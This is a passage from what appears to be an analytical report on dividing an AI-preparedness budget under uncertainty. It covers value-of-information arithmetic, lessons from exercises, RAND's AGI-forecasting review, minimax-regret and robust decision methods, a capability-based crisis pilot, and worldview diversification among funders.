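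Defence planners have the longest experience with this. Admiral Chester Nimitz recalled that games at the US Naval War College had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks, though winning the war may have coloured his memory. In the Millennium Challenge exercise of 2002, a retired general playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet in a simulated surprise attack. This was valuable information, but the organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next.

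The design of a game can also bias its result. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted war games are more likely to end in escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the harm to people. If this is right, a quick, abstract exercise about an AI crisis could make officials expect a more aggressive response than real ministers would choose.

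Pandemic planning offers the clearest test, because a pandemic followed. In 2016, the British government rehearsed a severe flu pandemic for three days in Exercise Cygnus. According to Peters, in *Lloyd*, a news report on evidence to the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, the exercise's final report found that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient" for the extreme demands of such a pandemic. The inquiry also heard that the government had kept the lessons secret from local councils, which would have had to act on many of them.

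The Covid inquiry concluded that Britain had failed to learn fully from past exercises (summarised in NHS Providers, 2024). One cause was turnover among ministers and civil servants, through which government lost knowledge of what earlier exercises had found, according to Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response* (2024). Cygnus was like a study that correctly answers "late" when the funder stays with Programme A anyway. A funder who pays for an AI exercise should therefore also pay someone to follow up its findings a year later.

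Evidence from other countries is a little more favourable. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that countries that had taken part in joint regional exercises thought the exercises had improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic. But participants rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, which is the main thing an exercise must do to provide much useful information. Exercises also test only the part of a crisis they rehearse. *Pandemic influenza preparedness and health systems challenges in Asia* reports that six Asian countries had mostly practised containing an outbreak early, and had done little to practise what to do once it had spread.

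Most evaluations measure only what participants say about themselves. *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings*, for example, found that staff felt significantly more prepared for an outbreak afterwards but did not measure whether they did anything differently.

### What RAND's review of AGI forecasting recommends

In April 2026, RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of attempts to predict when AGI will arrive. It compares expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, trend extrapolation, and scenarios. The researchers say their review is not systematic because much of the relevant work appears on blogs and forums. Language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

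Forecasts from most of these methods have moved earlier. AI researchers' median date for machines that can outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though its definition is easier to meet than the surveys'. Forecasts also depend heavily on the definition used. The 2023 survey's median date for full automation of labour was 2116.

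The review finds serious gaps in the methods:

- Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, and skill at short-term forecasts may not carry over.
- AI systems quickly reach the top scores on many public tests, and developers can train for those tests.
- Small teams built the most influential models, and no one has systematically reproduced them.
- The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research belongs to the companies.

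One forecast that the review cites has since come true. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30 per cent or less. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). One result can't show who forecasts well in general, but it is a reason not to build a budget around the more cautious experts' dates.

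The review advises decision-makers to prepare for a range of futures rather than keep looking for the most likely date. It says they should favour investments that are useful in all of those futures, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination. If a policy makes sense only on one timeline, they should say so and decide what evidence would make them reconsider. The review suggests two triggers for reconsidering: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

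These triggers need more precise definitions. The 46 per cent that OpenAI reported for October is a success rate on selected tasks, so it does not show that AI does close to half of all research. The review warns against automatic "trip wires", because AI has already passed several remarkable milestones without much change in policy. In RAND exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

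An investment that does well in every future also reduces the value of further study. Suppose the funder in the example finds a Programme C, such as independent testing of AI systems, that yields 7 whether AI comes soon or late. The funder can then expect 7 without the study and 7.7 with it, so the most worth paying for the study falls from 22 to 9 per cent of the budget.

The review's advice is sensible but incomplete for someone dividing a fixed sum. It doesn't rank the broadly useful investments it recommends or estimate their returns. A programme can be useful in every future and still do less good than the alternatives in each. The review also acknowledges that on the shortest timelines, many of its recommended preparations would come too late to matter.

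### Vivid stories, delay and foregone conclusions

A detailed story can make its events seem more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break after an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

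Phadnis and colleagues found something similar in experts' advice. Experts who changed their minds about an investment after working through one scenario usually moved in the direction that the scenario favoured. They became more favourable in 63 per cent of cases when their group had judged the investment useful in that scenario, and less favourable in 69 per cent when the group had judged it wasteful. This is only indirect evidence of the bias, because the researchers didn't ask the experts how likely they thought the scenario was.

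In the two-programme example, a gripping story about AI arriving soon might raise the funder's estimate from 50 to 80 per cent without giving it any new evidence. At 80 per cent, the study could no longer change the funder's choice, so the funder would lose the 1.7 that the study could have added. Planners can reduce this risk by writing down their probabilities before they read anything and by giving contrasting scenarios equal detail. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, shows why a funder shouldn't treat a scenario's dates as a plan. By the end of 2025, its lead author, Kokotajlo, had moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030.

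Health economists subtract the harm done by delay from a study's value. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence* defines a study's expected net gain as its added value minus its price and the harm done by putting off the decision. In the paper's example, even a free study does more harm than good if waiting for it reduces the good done by more than 22 per cent. But a funder rarely has to hold back its whole budget. It can immediately pay for whatever it would support under any result, and a two-hour exercise or a month of interviews delays the rest very little.

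Planners tend to study what they already intend to do, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Chermack and colleagues describe how a team at NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote scenarios in which private companies and other countries played a larger part in human spaceflight. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders rejected these scenarios and wrote their own, in which the centre stayed dominant. The rejected ideas later led to partnerships with industry and a new post of chief technologist, so the work wasn't wasted. But a funder in a hurry can't count on its leaders changing their minds over several years.

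A funder can guard against this by writing down, before it commissions a study, which grant it would cut or increase after each possible result. If the staff can't name a grant that would change, they should cancel the study. It also helps to have people outside the leadership write the scenarios, as NASA did, and to agree beforehand that the leaders can't replace scenarios they dislike.

### How large a share this can justify

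Small changes to the example greatly reduce what the study is worth. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Most the study is worth, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|
| Original example | 22% |
| The study is right 60 per cent of the time | 6% |
| Free published work is already right 70 per cent of the time, and the study raises this to 80 | 8% |
| A third programme yields 7 in either future | 9% |
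| Returns follow a square root, and the funder can split its money between A and B | 10% |
| The funder starts out 20 per cent sure that AI will come soon | 2% |
| The funder starts out 80 per cent sure that AI will come soon | 0% |

The square-root case is the most realistic for a funder with several activities. Because returns diminish, the funder would put 54 per cent of its money into A and 46 per cent into B even without a study. This split already limits its loss if it is wrong, so it gains less from a study.

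Nobody knows how accurate scenario work is, and many scenarios don't try to predict which future will come. The 80 per cent in the example is therefore generous. The argument can justify paying for a particular study that has a fair chance of changing how a large sum is spent, but it can't justify giving scenario planning as a whole a fixed share of the budget, such as a fifth.

A reasonable share of the budget to spend on information is probably 1 to 3 per cent for most funders, and perhaps 5 per cent for one that faces a real choice between very different programmes. For the foundation with $10 million, 3 per cent is $300,000, enough for a small team to spend a year on one question. For a funder with $1 billion, it is $30 million. A larger budget doesn't make a study more accurate, so the share should fall as the budget grows, and fall further when other organisations publish good work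 that anyone can use.

Some exercises are worth funding for other reasons, such as introducing officials who will have to work together in a crisis. A funder should compare that benefit with what the same money would do in governance or diplomacy. It should also compare scenario planning with other ways of buying information. If the funder wants to know whether AI is displacing young workers, it will probably learn more from a labour-market survey than from another scenario.

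## Choosing a split without agreed probabilities

Many groups have no agreed probability like the one the funder had when choosing between Programme A and Programme B. Their members disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive, and no study they could afford would settle the question in time.

**Deep uncertainty** exists when decision-makers cannot agree on the probabilities or the possible outcomes. The definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also covers disagreement about how actions lead to results and how to value those results. A dispute over values is a separate problem because no fact about the future would settle it.

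Nobody has records of earlier arrivals of advanced AI, and people who follow the field closely, such as Erdil and Kokotajlo, still disagree widely about its timing. A fire insurer faces a milder kind of uncertainty because it has decades of records showing roughly how many houses burn down, even though it can't tell which ones will.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways a group can go wrong by insisting on a forecast before it acts. Its members may argue about the forecast and never get to the plan, or they may agree on a forecast and choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

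### Three rules for the same two programmes

Programme A does 10 units of good if advanced AI comes soon and 2 if it comes late. Programme B does 3 and 8. Suppose the funder can divide its budget, with a share x going to A, and that returns don't diminish. The good it does is then:

- 10x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + 7x if AI comes soon
- 2x + 8(1 − x) = 8 − 6x if AI comes late

A funder who maximises expected value at even odds averages the two and gets 5.5 + 0.5x, which rises with x, so the funder gives all the money to A. The funder does the same whenever the chance of "soon" is above 6/13, or about 46 per cent, and gives all the money to B when the chance is lower. Two colleagues who put the chance at 45 and 48 per cent would therefore recommend opposite budgets.

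**Minimax regret** means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which requires no probabilities. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defines regret as the shortfall from the best choice available in the future that occurs. If AI comes soon, the best choice is to put everything in A, so the regret is 10 − (3 + 7x) = 7(1 − x). If it comes late, the best choice is to put everything in B, so the regret is 8 − (8 − 6x) = 6x. Moving money into A lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Solving 7(1 − x) = 6x gives x = 7/13, or 54 per cent in A.

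**Maximin** means choosing the split whose worst outcome is as good as possible. Putting more in A improves the outcome if AI comes soon and worsens it if AI comes late, so the worst outcome is best when the two outcomes are equal. If x is the share of the budget in A, they are equal when 3 + 7x = 8 − 6x, which gives x = 5/13, or about 38 per cent.

| Rule | Share in A | Good done if soon | Good done if late | Largest regret |
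|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at even odds | 100% | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Minimax regret | 54% | 6.8 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Maximin | 38% | 5.7 | 5.7 | 4.3 |

In this example, the last dollar in each programme does as much good as the first, so the split comes from the decision rule alone and not from diminishing returns, the usual reason for dividing a budget. Manski explains the split in terms of two possible errors, choosing A when B is better and choosing B when A is better. A funder that divides its budget makes a bit of both errors but limits the size of each. According to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), minimax regret always leads to a mixture when either of two options might turn out better. If the funder can't divide its money, a result in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) implies that it should choose the programme that would have received more than half.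 Here that is A, which has a largest regret of 6, compared with 7 for B.

A funder should know why it is diversifying, because the reason determines how it should respond to new evidence. With square-root returns and even odds, maximising expected value also puts 54 per cent in A, so two funders could hold identical portfolios for unrelated reasons. If the chance of "soon" then rose to 80 per cent, the funder diversifying because of diminishing returns should move to 82 per cent in A, while the one using minimax regret would stay at 54.

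Maximin doesn't always produce a mixture. Suppose the funder adds a third future, such as a war between major powers, in which A does 2 units of good and B does 3. Every dollar in A makes the worst outcome worse, so maximin puts everything in B. Minimax regret still puts 54 per cent in A, because the choice makes little difference in a war and the regret there is at most 1. A funder that uses maximin can end up planning its whole budget around a future in which it can hardly help. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, also finds that maximin is often too conservative.

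### Stress-testing a split

A preparedness budget has more than two options and many more than two futures. **Robust Decision Making**, a method from RAND, handles this by starting with plans and looking for the conditions in which they fail. Lempert and colleagues set out four steps:

1. The people deciding agree on their goals, the choices open to them and the uncertainties that might matter.
2. Analysts run each candidate plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
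3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. They compare the plans, add new ones that might withstand those conditions, and repeat the process until the group settles on a plan.

RAND used the method with a water agency in southern California, whose 2005 plan relied on much more groundwater and recycled water and did not account for climate change. The analysts tested the plan in 200 cases, and it failed in 120, with failure defined as costs at least 20 per cent above the original estimate. Most of the failures combined three conditions: at least 10 per cent less rain, less of that rain soaking into the ground, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. People who doubted climate change could still discuss what the agency should do if all three happened together.

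The search can also show that a conclusion rests on a single doubtful assumption. In 2007, Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies had estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 inputs and found that under almost any other assumption about those payments, renewal would save taxpayers money.

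These are RAND's own examples of its own method, and fewer failures in a model don't guarantee more water. But a preparedness funder can do a small version with a spreadsheet. Take the worked example with a budget of 100, and suppose that the funder can't settle three questions before it has to choose:

- Does all 250 of other people's economic spending count, or only 25?
- Does all 150 of their alignment spending count, or only 50?
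- Can international engagement use any amount, or only 15?

The answers combine into eight cases. The table compares four plans with the best possible split in each case. The numbers in each split are for alignment research, scenario planning, economic transition work, governance, and international engagement, in that order.

| Plan | Split | Largest shortfall | Cases more than 20% short |
|---|---|---|---|
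| Best split on the original assumptions | 19, 11, 0, 26, 44 | 37% | 4 of 8 |
| Split by weight, ignoring others' spending | 40, 5, 15, 25, 15 | 16% | None |
| Best split if international engagement can use only 15 | 36, 13, 0, 36, 15 | 19% | None |
| Revised split | 42, 8, 12, 20, 18 | 14% | None |

The first plan does the most good possible if the original assumptions hold, but it falls more than 20 per cent short of the best possible result in four of the eight cases. In all four, international engagement can use only 15. The funder can therefore see which assumption to worry about without assigning any probabilities. The revised split does 13 per cent less good than the first plan if the original assumptions hold, but it never falls more than 14 per cent short in any of the eight cases.

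Splitting by weight ignores what others spend, but it does surprisingly well, partly because of how the cases were chosen. Two of the three questions are about whether others spend less than they seem to, and splitting by weight is the right answer when others spend nothing. It could look much worse with a different set of questions.

### Signposts that change the split

A funder can also make a plan more robust by changing it when a signpost shows which scenario is occurring. To be useful for a budget, a signpost needs a threshold and an agreed change in spending once it is crossed.

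Adding a signpost to the Californian agency's plan cut its failures from 120 to about 30, with the same initial investments. The agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap passed a set size. It eventually chose a version with some extra early work on recycling and on storing water from wet years. This version failed in 25 cases. Including every early improvement would have removed nearly all the failures, but the plan would have been much harder to carry out.

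In the worked example, the funder could first give international engagement 15 and hold back the other 29 until grantees had hired the advisers and arranged the meetings they promised. If they hadn't, the 29 would go mostly to alignment research and governance. This would cut the first plan's largest shortfall from 37 per cent to less than 20 per cent, if the held-back money kept its value.

Signposts can also mislead. Mengesha, who proposed the registry of crisis plans, points out that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed warnings let harm build up unseen. To work out the effect of a misleading signpost for Programmes A and B, suppose the funder commits half its budget at the minimax-regret split and holds the other half until a signpost points to one future.

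If the signpost is right, the funder's regret falls from 3.2 to 1.6. If it points to "late" when AI is about to arrive, the second half goes to B and the regret rises to 5.1. On average, the signpost lowers the funder's regret if it is right more than 54 per cent of the time, whichever future occurs. At 80 per cent, the average regret is no more than 2.3. A funder with little idea how reliable its signpost is should shift only a small part of the budget in response to it.

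Sarma and colleagues, in RAND's review of AGI forecasting, recommend different signposts for different kinds of work. Safety and security measures should be based on what a model can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait for data on job losses, wages and productivity, if governments have already built the systems to deliver that help. They also accept that waiting for economic data could fail if AI automated a large share of office work at once.

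For international engagement, a funder might watch whether one side answers when the other uses the new incident channel. For governance, it might watch whether a legislature schedules a vote. Both signs are hard to dispute, which matters when several people must act on the same one.

The review also objects that people can't specify thresholds for automatic "trip wires" well in advance and will dispute their meaning when the time comes. One compromise is for the agreed change to go ahead unless the board votes against it within a month. Someone also has to keep collecting the data. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, this kind of monitoring turns into occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

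### A pilot for AI crises

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues tried this approach on government planning. Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Influenza topped Britain's list from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. The researchers instead asked which capabilities a government would need across many different crises.

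They chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class, they used three either-or questions to generate scenarios. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether someone intended the harm, whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acted without human approval. The three questions give eight combinations of answers per class, or 32 in total, although the paper reports 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another. When several scenarios fitted a combination, the team generally took the most severe.

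The team defined a capability as an action that a government can take on a target, such as containing a model that is already in use, and listed 65 of them. For each capability in each scenario, raters first answered three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
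- Would the response fail without it?

They then used two three-point scales, one for how much the capability would change the outcome and one for how much harm its use would cause. The scales are coarse because a few raters can produce a reliable rough order more easily than a precise score.

Finally, the team applied five decision rules to the same ratings. A capability's score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it qualifies.

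| Decision rule | When a capability qualifies |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | It is load-bearing in a scenario that threatens human existence |

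The capabilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. If a full study confirmed this, a government could start on both before its ministers had agreed how much risk to accept. As inexpensive first steps, the researchers suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking that officials have working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.

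Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. Some needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities the team had rated, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had all 12, and each worked 90 per cent of the time independently of the others, all 12 would work at once only 28 per cent of the time. The capabilities are complements, so closing one gap may achieve little while others remain. Governments would also find it harder to improvise in these scenarios than in cyberattacks or biological emergencies, where existing agencies could handle more of the response.

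The researchers call these numbers illustrative and say they "hold lightly" to the ranking. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did so themselves rather than using a panel of outside experts. A full study would take thousands of expert judgements. The researchers tried using language models as raters, but say the models' ratings would first need checking against those of experts.

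Even a full study would not show how to divide a budget, because the ratings don't include what each capability would cost to build. The researchers describe the result as an ordering rather than an allocation of resources. A funder could use the ordering to draw up a list of proposals, then estimate the marginal return on each. The pilot gives some reason to put governance and international engagement on that list, but not to move money away from alignment research.

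### What these methods can get wrong

The answers depend heavily on which futures the planners list. When the US government drew up 15 scenarios for national emergency planning, 12 involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also weighted towards terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their library fits a world of rapid AI progress better than a slow one. In the two-programme example, suppose the funder adds a future in which AI comes so late that A does 1 unit of good and B does 12. Under minimax regret, A's share of the budget then falls from 54 to 39 per cent, however unlikely that future is. Expected value also requires a list of futures, but a funder using it can give a far-fetched one very little weight.

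Critics can see where the bias might be if the questions are chosen first and every combination is filled in, as in the pilot. A funder could also let someone who opposes its plan add a future to the list. Neither step helps with futures nobody has imagined. Manski notes that decision theory assumes a complete list and doesn't cover possibilities left off it.

A stranger weakness of minimax regret is that its ranking of two options can change when someone adds a third that nobody chooses. Suppose the funder can also choose Programme D, which does no good if AI comes soon and 10 units of good if it comes late. The best result in the late future rises from 8 to 10, so the largest regret from choosing A rises from 6 to 8, while the largest regret from choosing B stays at 7. Neither of the following funders gives D any money, but one who must choose a single programme switches from A to B, and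 one who can divide the budget cuts A's share from 54 to 38 per cent.

Statisticians have known about this since 1951, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) still treats it as a standard feature of the rule. The defence is that D has some relevance, because it shows that the funder could have done more good in the late future. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) explains that adding an option can't change the decision if an existing option does at least as well in every future, unless the funder chooses the added one. This limits the problem, but a colleague who wanted less money for A could still get it by proposing a long shot. A funder should therefore include only programmes that it could really fund, and check whether removing any programme that receives no money changes the split.

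A more serious complaint is that these rules leave out what planners know about the probabilities. If the chance of "soon" is 90 per cent, the minimax-regret split does 6.6 units of good on average, 29 per cent less than the 9.2 from putting everything in A. At even odds the loss is only 4 per cent, so ignoring the probabilities does little harm when they are close to even but much more when they aren't. Planners do know some things about AI's future. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as fairly robust signals, but forecasts of particular dates as weak ones.

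A funder can use a range of probabilities when its advisers can't agree on one. Suppose they agree only that the chance of "soon" is between 20 and 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, a dollar in A does 1.8 more expected good than a dollar in B, and at 20 per cent it does 3.4 less. If the funder puts a share x of its budget in A, it falls short of the best choice by 1.8(1 − x) per dollar at 60 per cent and by 3.4x at 20 per cent. Setting these equal puts about 35 per cent in A and limits the shortfall to about 1.2 per dollar anywhere in the range. As the advisers narrow the range, the rule comes closer to maximizing expected value. This seems the most sensible approach for most preparedness funders, who usually know enough to rule out some probabilities but not enough to settle on one.

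"No-regret" measures can also have little effect when they are most needed. In the pilot, mobilising institutions helped in many scenarios but was decisive in only 4 per cent of them. Containing a model already in use was decisive in 32 per cent, the highest score under that rule. A funder who bought only broadly useful measures could be slightly better prepared for every crisis but still unable to stop the worst one.

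A funder who concentrates on the worst case can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a sufficiently terrible outcome. Sarma and colleagues make this point about planning for very early AGI, where the harms of excessive caution, such as research that nobody pursues, are real but hard to see. A reasonable compromise is to pay for cheap, broadly useful measures first, then rank the remaining proposals using only the severe scenarios. The funder can set aside part of the budget for the highest-ranked proposals, as long as the other capabilities they depend on already exist or someone else is paying for them.

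## Dividing money among people with different views of the risk

A range of probabilities helps when advisers disagree about dates, but much less when one fears AI systems that escape human control, another fears people who use AI to seize power, and a third cares most about workers who are losing their jobs now. These advisers hold different **worldviews**, or connected sets of beliefs about which AI risks matter, how likely they are and what counts as a good outcome. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes the uncertainty between worldviews as a mixture of doubts about facts, about morality and about how to handle doubt itself, which are sometimes very hard to separate.

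### Five views and what their holders would fund first

People who think misaligned AI is the main danger expect systems that are more capable than their makers and pursue goals nobody chose. Building such a system might be an irreversible mistake, so they would fund alignment research first, especially tests that still work when a model recognises them. They value governance mainly as a way to get developers to use the results.

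Others worry that obedient AI systems could help someone seize power. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, but an obedient AI workforce would not refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) calls for rules on how the most capable systems may be used and for checks that a model has no secret loyalty to one person. A funder with this view would put governance first, and might think that alignment research without it gives a would-be ruler a more reliable tool. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a Freedom Track for related work, and its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* asks for projects that protect free speech, privacy and self-government as AI concentrates authority.

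Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because institutions adapt slowly. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict the technology. A funder who agreed would start with cyber defences, better-staffed regulators and incident reporting, which help against both accidents and misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust plans to confine advanced AI to a few companies, because those companies would become single points of failure.

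People who put present harms and jobs first think the harm is already happening and that those who suffer it should help decide what to do. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, backed by ten philanthropies, offers $10 million for American projects in education, work and the arts led by the affected communities. Most of that falls under this report's categories of economic transition work and governance. Someone worried about misalignment would count very little of it as preparedness.

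Campaigners for a pause think nobody knows how to make much stronger AI systems safe, and that research won't catch up while companies keep racing to build them. They would fund public campaigns, talks on an international limit, and ways to check that data centres comply with it. Some would give nothing to alignment research inside AI companies, because it may make continued development look safer than it is.

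People with different views of the risk may consider each other's grants harmful, not just poor value. For example, a campaign to halt AI and a campaign against restrictions can use up both their budgets without changing the law.

Few people fit neatly into one camp. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

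In Field's survey, the experts least concerned about AI risk also knew the least about safety research. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic ideas better, but people who are already worried may read more about the subject. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. If ignorance causes some of the disagreement, a funder can pay for information before dividing the money, though this won't help when advisers know the same facts but want different things.

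### The case for separate pots

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its staff took seriously several worldviews that implied very different grants. They adopted **worldview diversification**, which means putting significant money behind every worldview the funder finds highly plausible. Karnofsky gave several arguments for this approach, which support rather different budgets.

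One argument for splitting the money among worldviews depends on diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that in fields such as AI risk, once a funder is giving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a standard grant does five units of good if it goes to the best one and one unit if it goes to any other. A funder with enough for ten grants does 2 × 5 = 10 units of good by giving them all to the best worldview, and 5 + 9 = 14 by giving one to each.

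This is a reason to fund all ten worldviews, but not equally. If good rises with spending to the power 0.3, which fits Karnofsky's guess, the best split gives about 53 per cent of the money to the best worldview and about 5 per cent to each of the others. This split does 15.7 units of good. Once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others, putting everything into it beats an equal split. If it is a hundred times as good, it should get about 99 per cent.

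Hidden mistakes strengthen the case for spreading the money. Suppose one of the ten is really worth 1,000 units per grant, but nobody knows which. An equal split is certain to include it. A funder who backs a single worldview has a one-in-ten chance of picking it and would then get 2,000 units, so the expected gain is about a fifth as large as with an equal split.

The fairness argument treats worldviews like ten people with different values who make an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. If whoever gets the fortune spends it only on their own cause, each person has a one in ten chance of getting 2 units of good by their own standards, or 0.2 units on average. If they agree that whoever gets the fortune will divide it equally, each is sure of 1 unit. The rich person then gets 1 unit instead of 2, while the other nine get 1 unit instead of none.

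This agreement is hypothetical, and its terms would probably take account of everyone's money. Karnofsky suggests that the parties might ask the rich party to give more to neglected areas. In the worked example, others already spent 250 on economic transition work. A person who cared mainly about jobs would have little reason to call it unfair if this funder's first grants went elsewhere, unless the existing money was paying for the wrong things.

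The last main argument for dividing the money is that it keeps options open. A funder with staff in several fields can expand quickly in one of them after changing its mind, and can advise donors with different views. This is a stronger reason to have a few people in each field than to give each field a large budget. Karnofsky estimated at the time that one full-time person with part-time help from one to three colleagues brought most of the benefit.

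Karnofsky limits the advice to divide money to relatively large funders who are seriously unsure which cause is best. Someone giving $100,000 a year can't give enough to any field for returns to fall, and someone who is highly confident in one cause has no reason to divide the money.

### Objections to the pots, and some replies

Karnofsky's 2016 essay gave no method for setting the shares, and critics can fairly call any particular set arbitrary. If the funder makes an equal pot for each of the five views above, the two held by people who most fear losing control of AI, misalignment and the pause, get 40 per cent of the money. If it instead treats these as one view with two strategies, they get 25 per cent, even though nothing about the world has changed.

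A funder can avoid this counting problem by basing each view's share on its **credence**, the probability the funder assigns to the view being right, because splitting a view in two also splits its credence. Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, moved in this direction with "buckets" of money whose size would depend on credence, on how much is at stake according to each worldview, and on possible fairness agreements between worldviews. The funder still has to guess the credences.

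Giving each view a fixed pot of money can also miss deals that every view would accept. Suppose people worried about misalignment and people worried about jobs each get $50. The first group favours alignment research and the second favours designing wage insurance. Each group thinks its own favourite does 1 unit of good per dollar and the other's does none. Both groups think a public body that tests AI agents for dangerous behaviour and for the jobs they can do would do 0.7 units per dollar. If both spend their whole pot on the public body, each gets 70 units of good by its own standards, compared with 50 if each funds its favourite.

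Each manager funds their favourite project because it returns 1 per unit spent, against 0.7 from the joint project, so each side ends up with 50 units. If both put everything into the joint project, each side would get 70. Managers can also trade over time. Wage insurance payments can wait until workers lose their jobs, so the manager of the jobs pot could lend money to alignment research now and get back more later. And two managers who are about to fund opposing campaigns could agree to cancel both.

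The managers could negotiate with each other, which is easy when they work for the same organisation. It is harder when each has promised donors that the money will serve one cause, or when one manager can't be sure that the other will keep a promise to repay in three years.

The objection about stakes is harder to answer. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that preventing extinction matters 1,000 times as much as anything else on the list. That view then has a weight of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, compared with 0.9 for the rest, so it gets 99 per cent of the money even with logarithmic returns. Karnofsky concedes that if one worldview's grants are orders of magnitude better than the others', the difference probably outweighs diminishing returns.

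He replies that the calculations are doubtful. Allowing for uncertainty about the whole method, he regards the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark of expected value". That may be wise, but he assumes most of what the critic disputes. The fairness argument is stronger here, because people can make a deal without agreeing on whose concerns are larger. But a funder who believes that extinction matters 1,000 times as much may see no reason to honour a deal that was never made.

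### Comparing views, voting and bargaining

Some philosophers would calculate **expected value across moral theories**. The funder estimates how much good each split does according to each theory, multiplies each estimate by its credence in that theory, and adds up the results. In the example, this method selects the joint project, because at equal credences a dollar scores 0.7 there and 0.5 in either favourite.

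To add the results, however, the funder needs an exchange rate between the theories' units. If a unit on the misalignment view counts for more than about 2.3 units on the jobs view, all the money goes to alignment research. Coefficient Giving's comparison of help for animals with help for people has the same problem. By Karnofsky's rough figures, charity for hens did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as charity for people if a year of a hen's life counted as much as a human year, and none if hens didn't count. He cited MacAskill's work on comparing theories that share no unit, but was unsure how useful such methods are.

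A **moral parliament**, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009, avoids the exchange rate. The funder imagines a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to the funder's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. With ordinary majority voting, a view with 51 per cent of the delegates could take everything. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each motion's chance of passing equalled its share of the vote. This lets a small group bargain, giving up influence on questions it cares little about to get its way on one it cares about a lot.

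Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use John Nash's bargaining formula. The funder starts with what each side would get if talks failed. Among the splits that leave nobody worse off than that, it chooses the one with the largest product of the sides' gains. Multiplying one side's units by 1,000 multiplies every product by 1,000 and leaves the choice unchanged, so a side can't dominate the split just because it sees higher stakes.

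The table applies these rules to the budget of 100 in the example.

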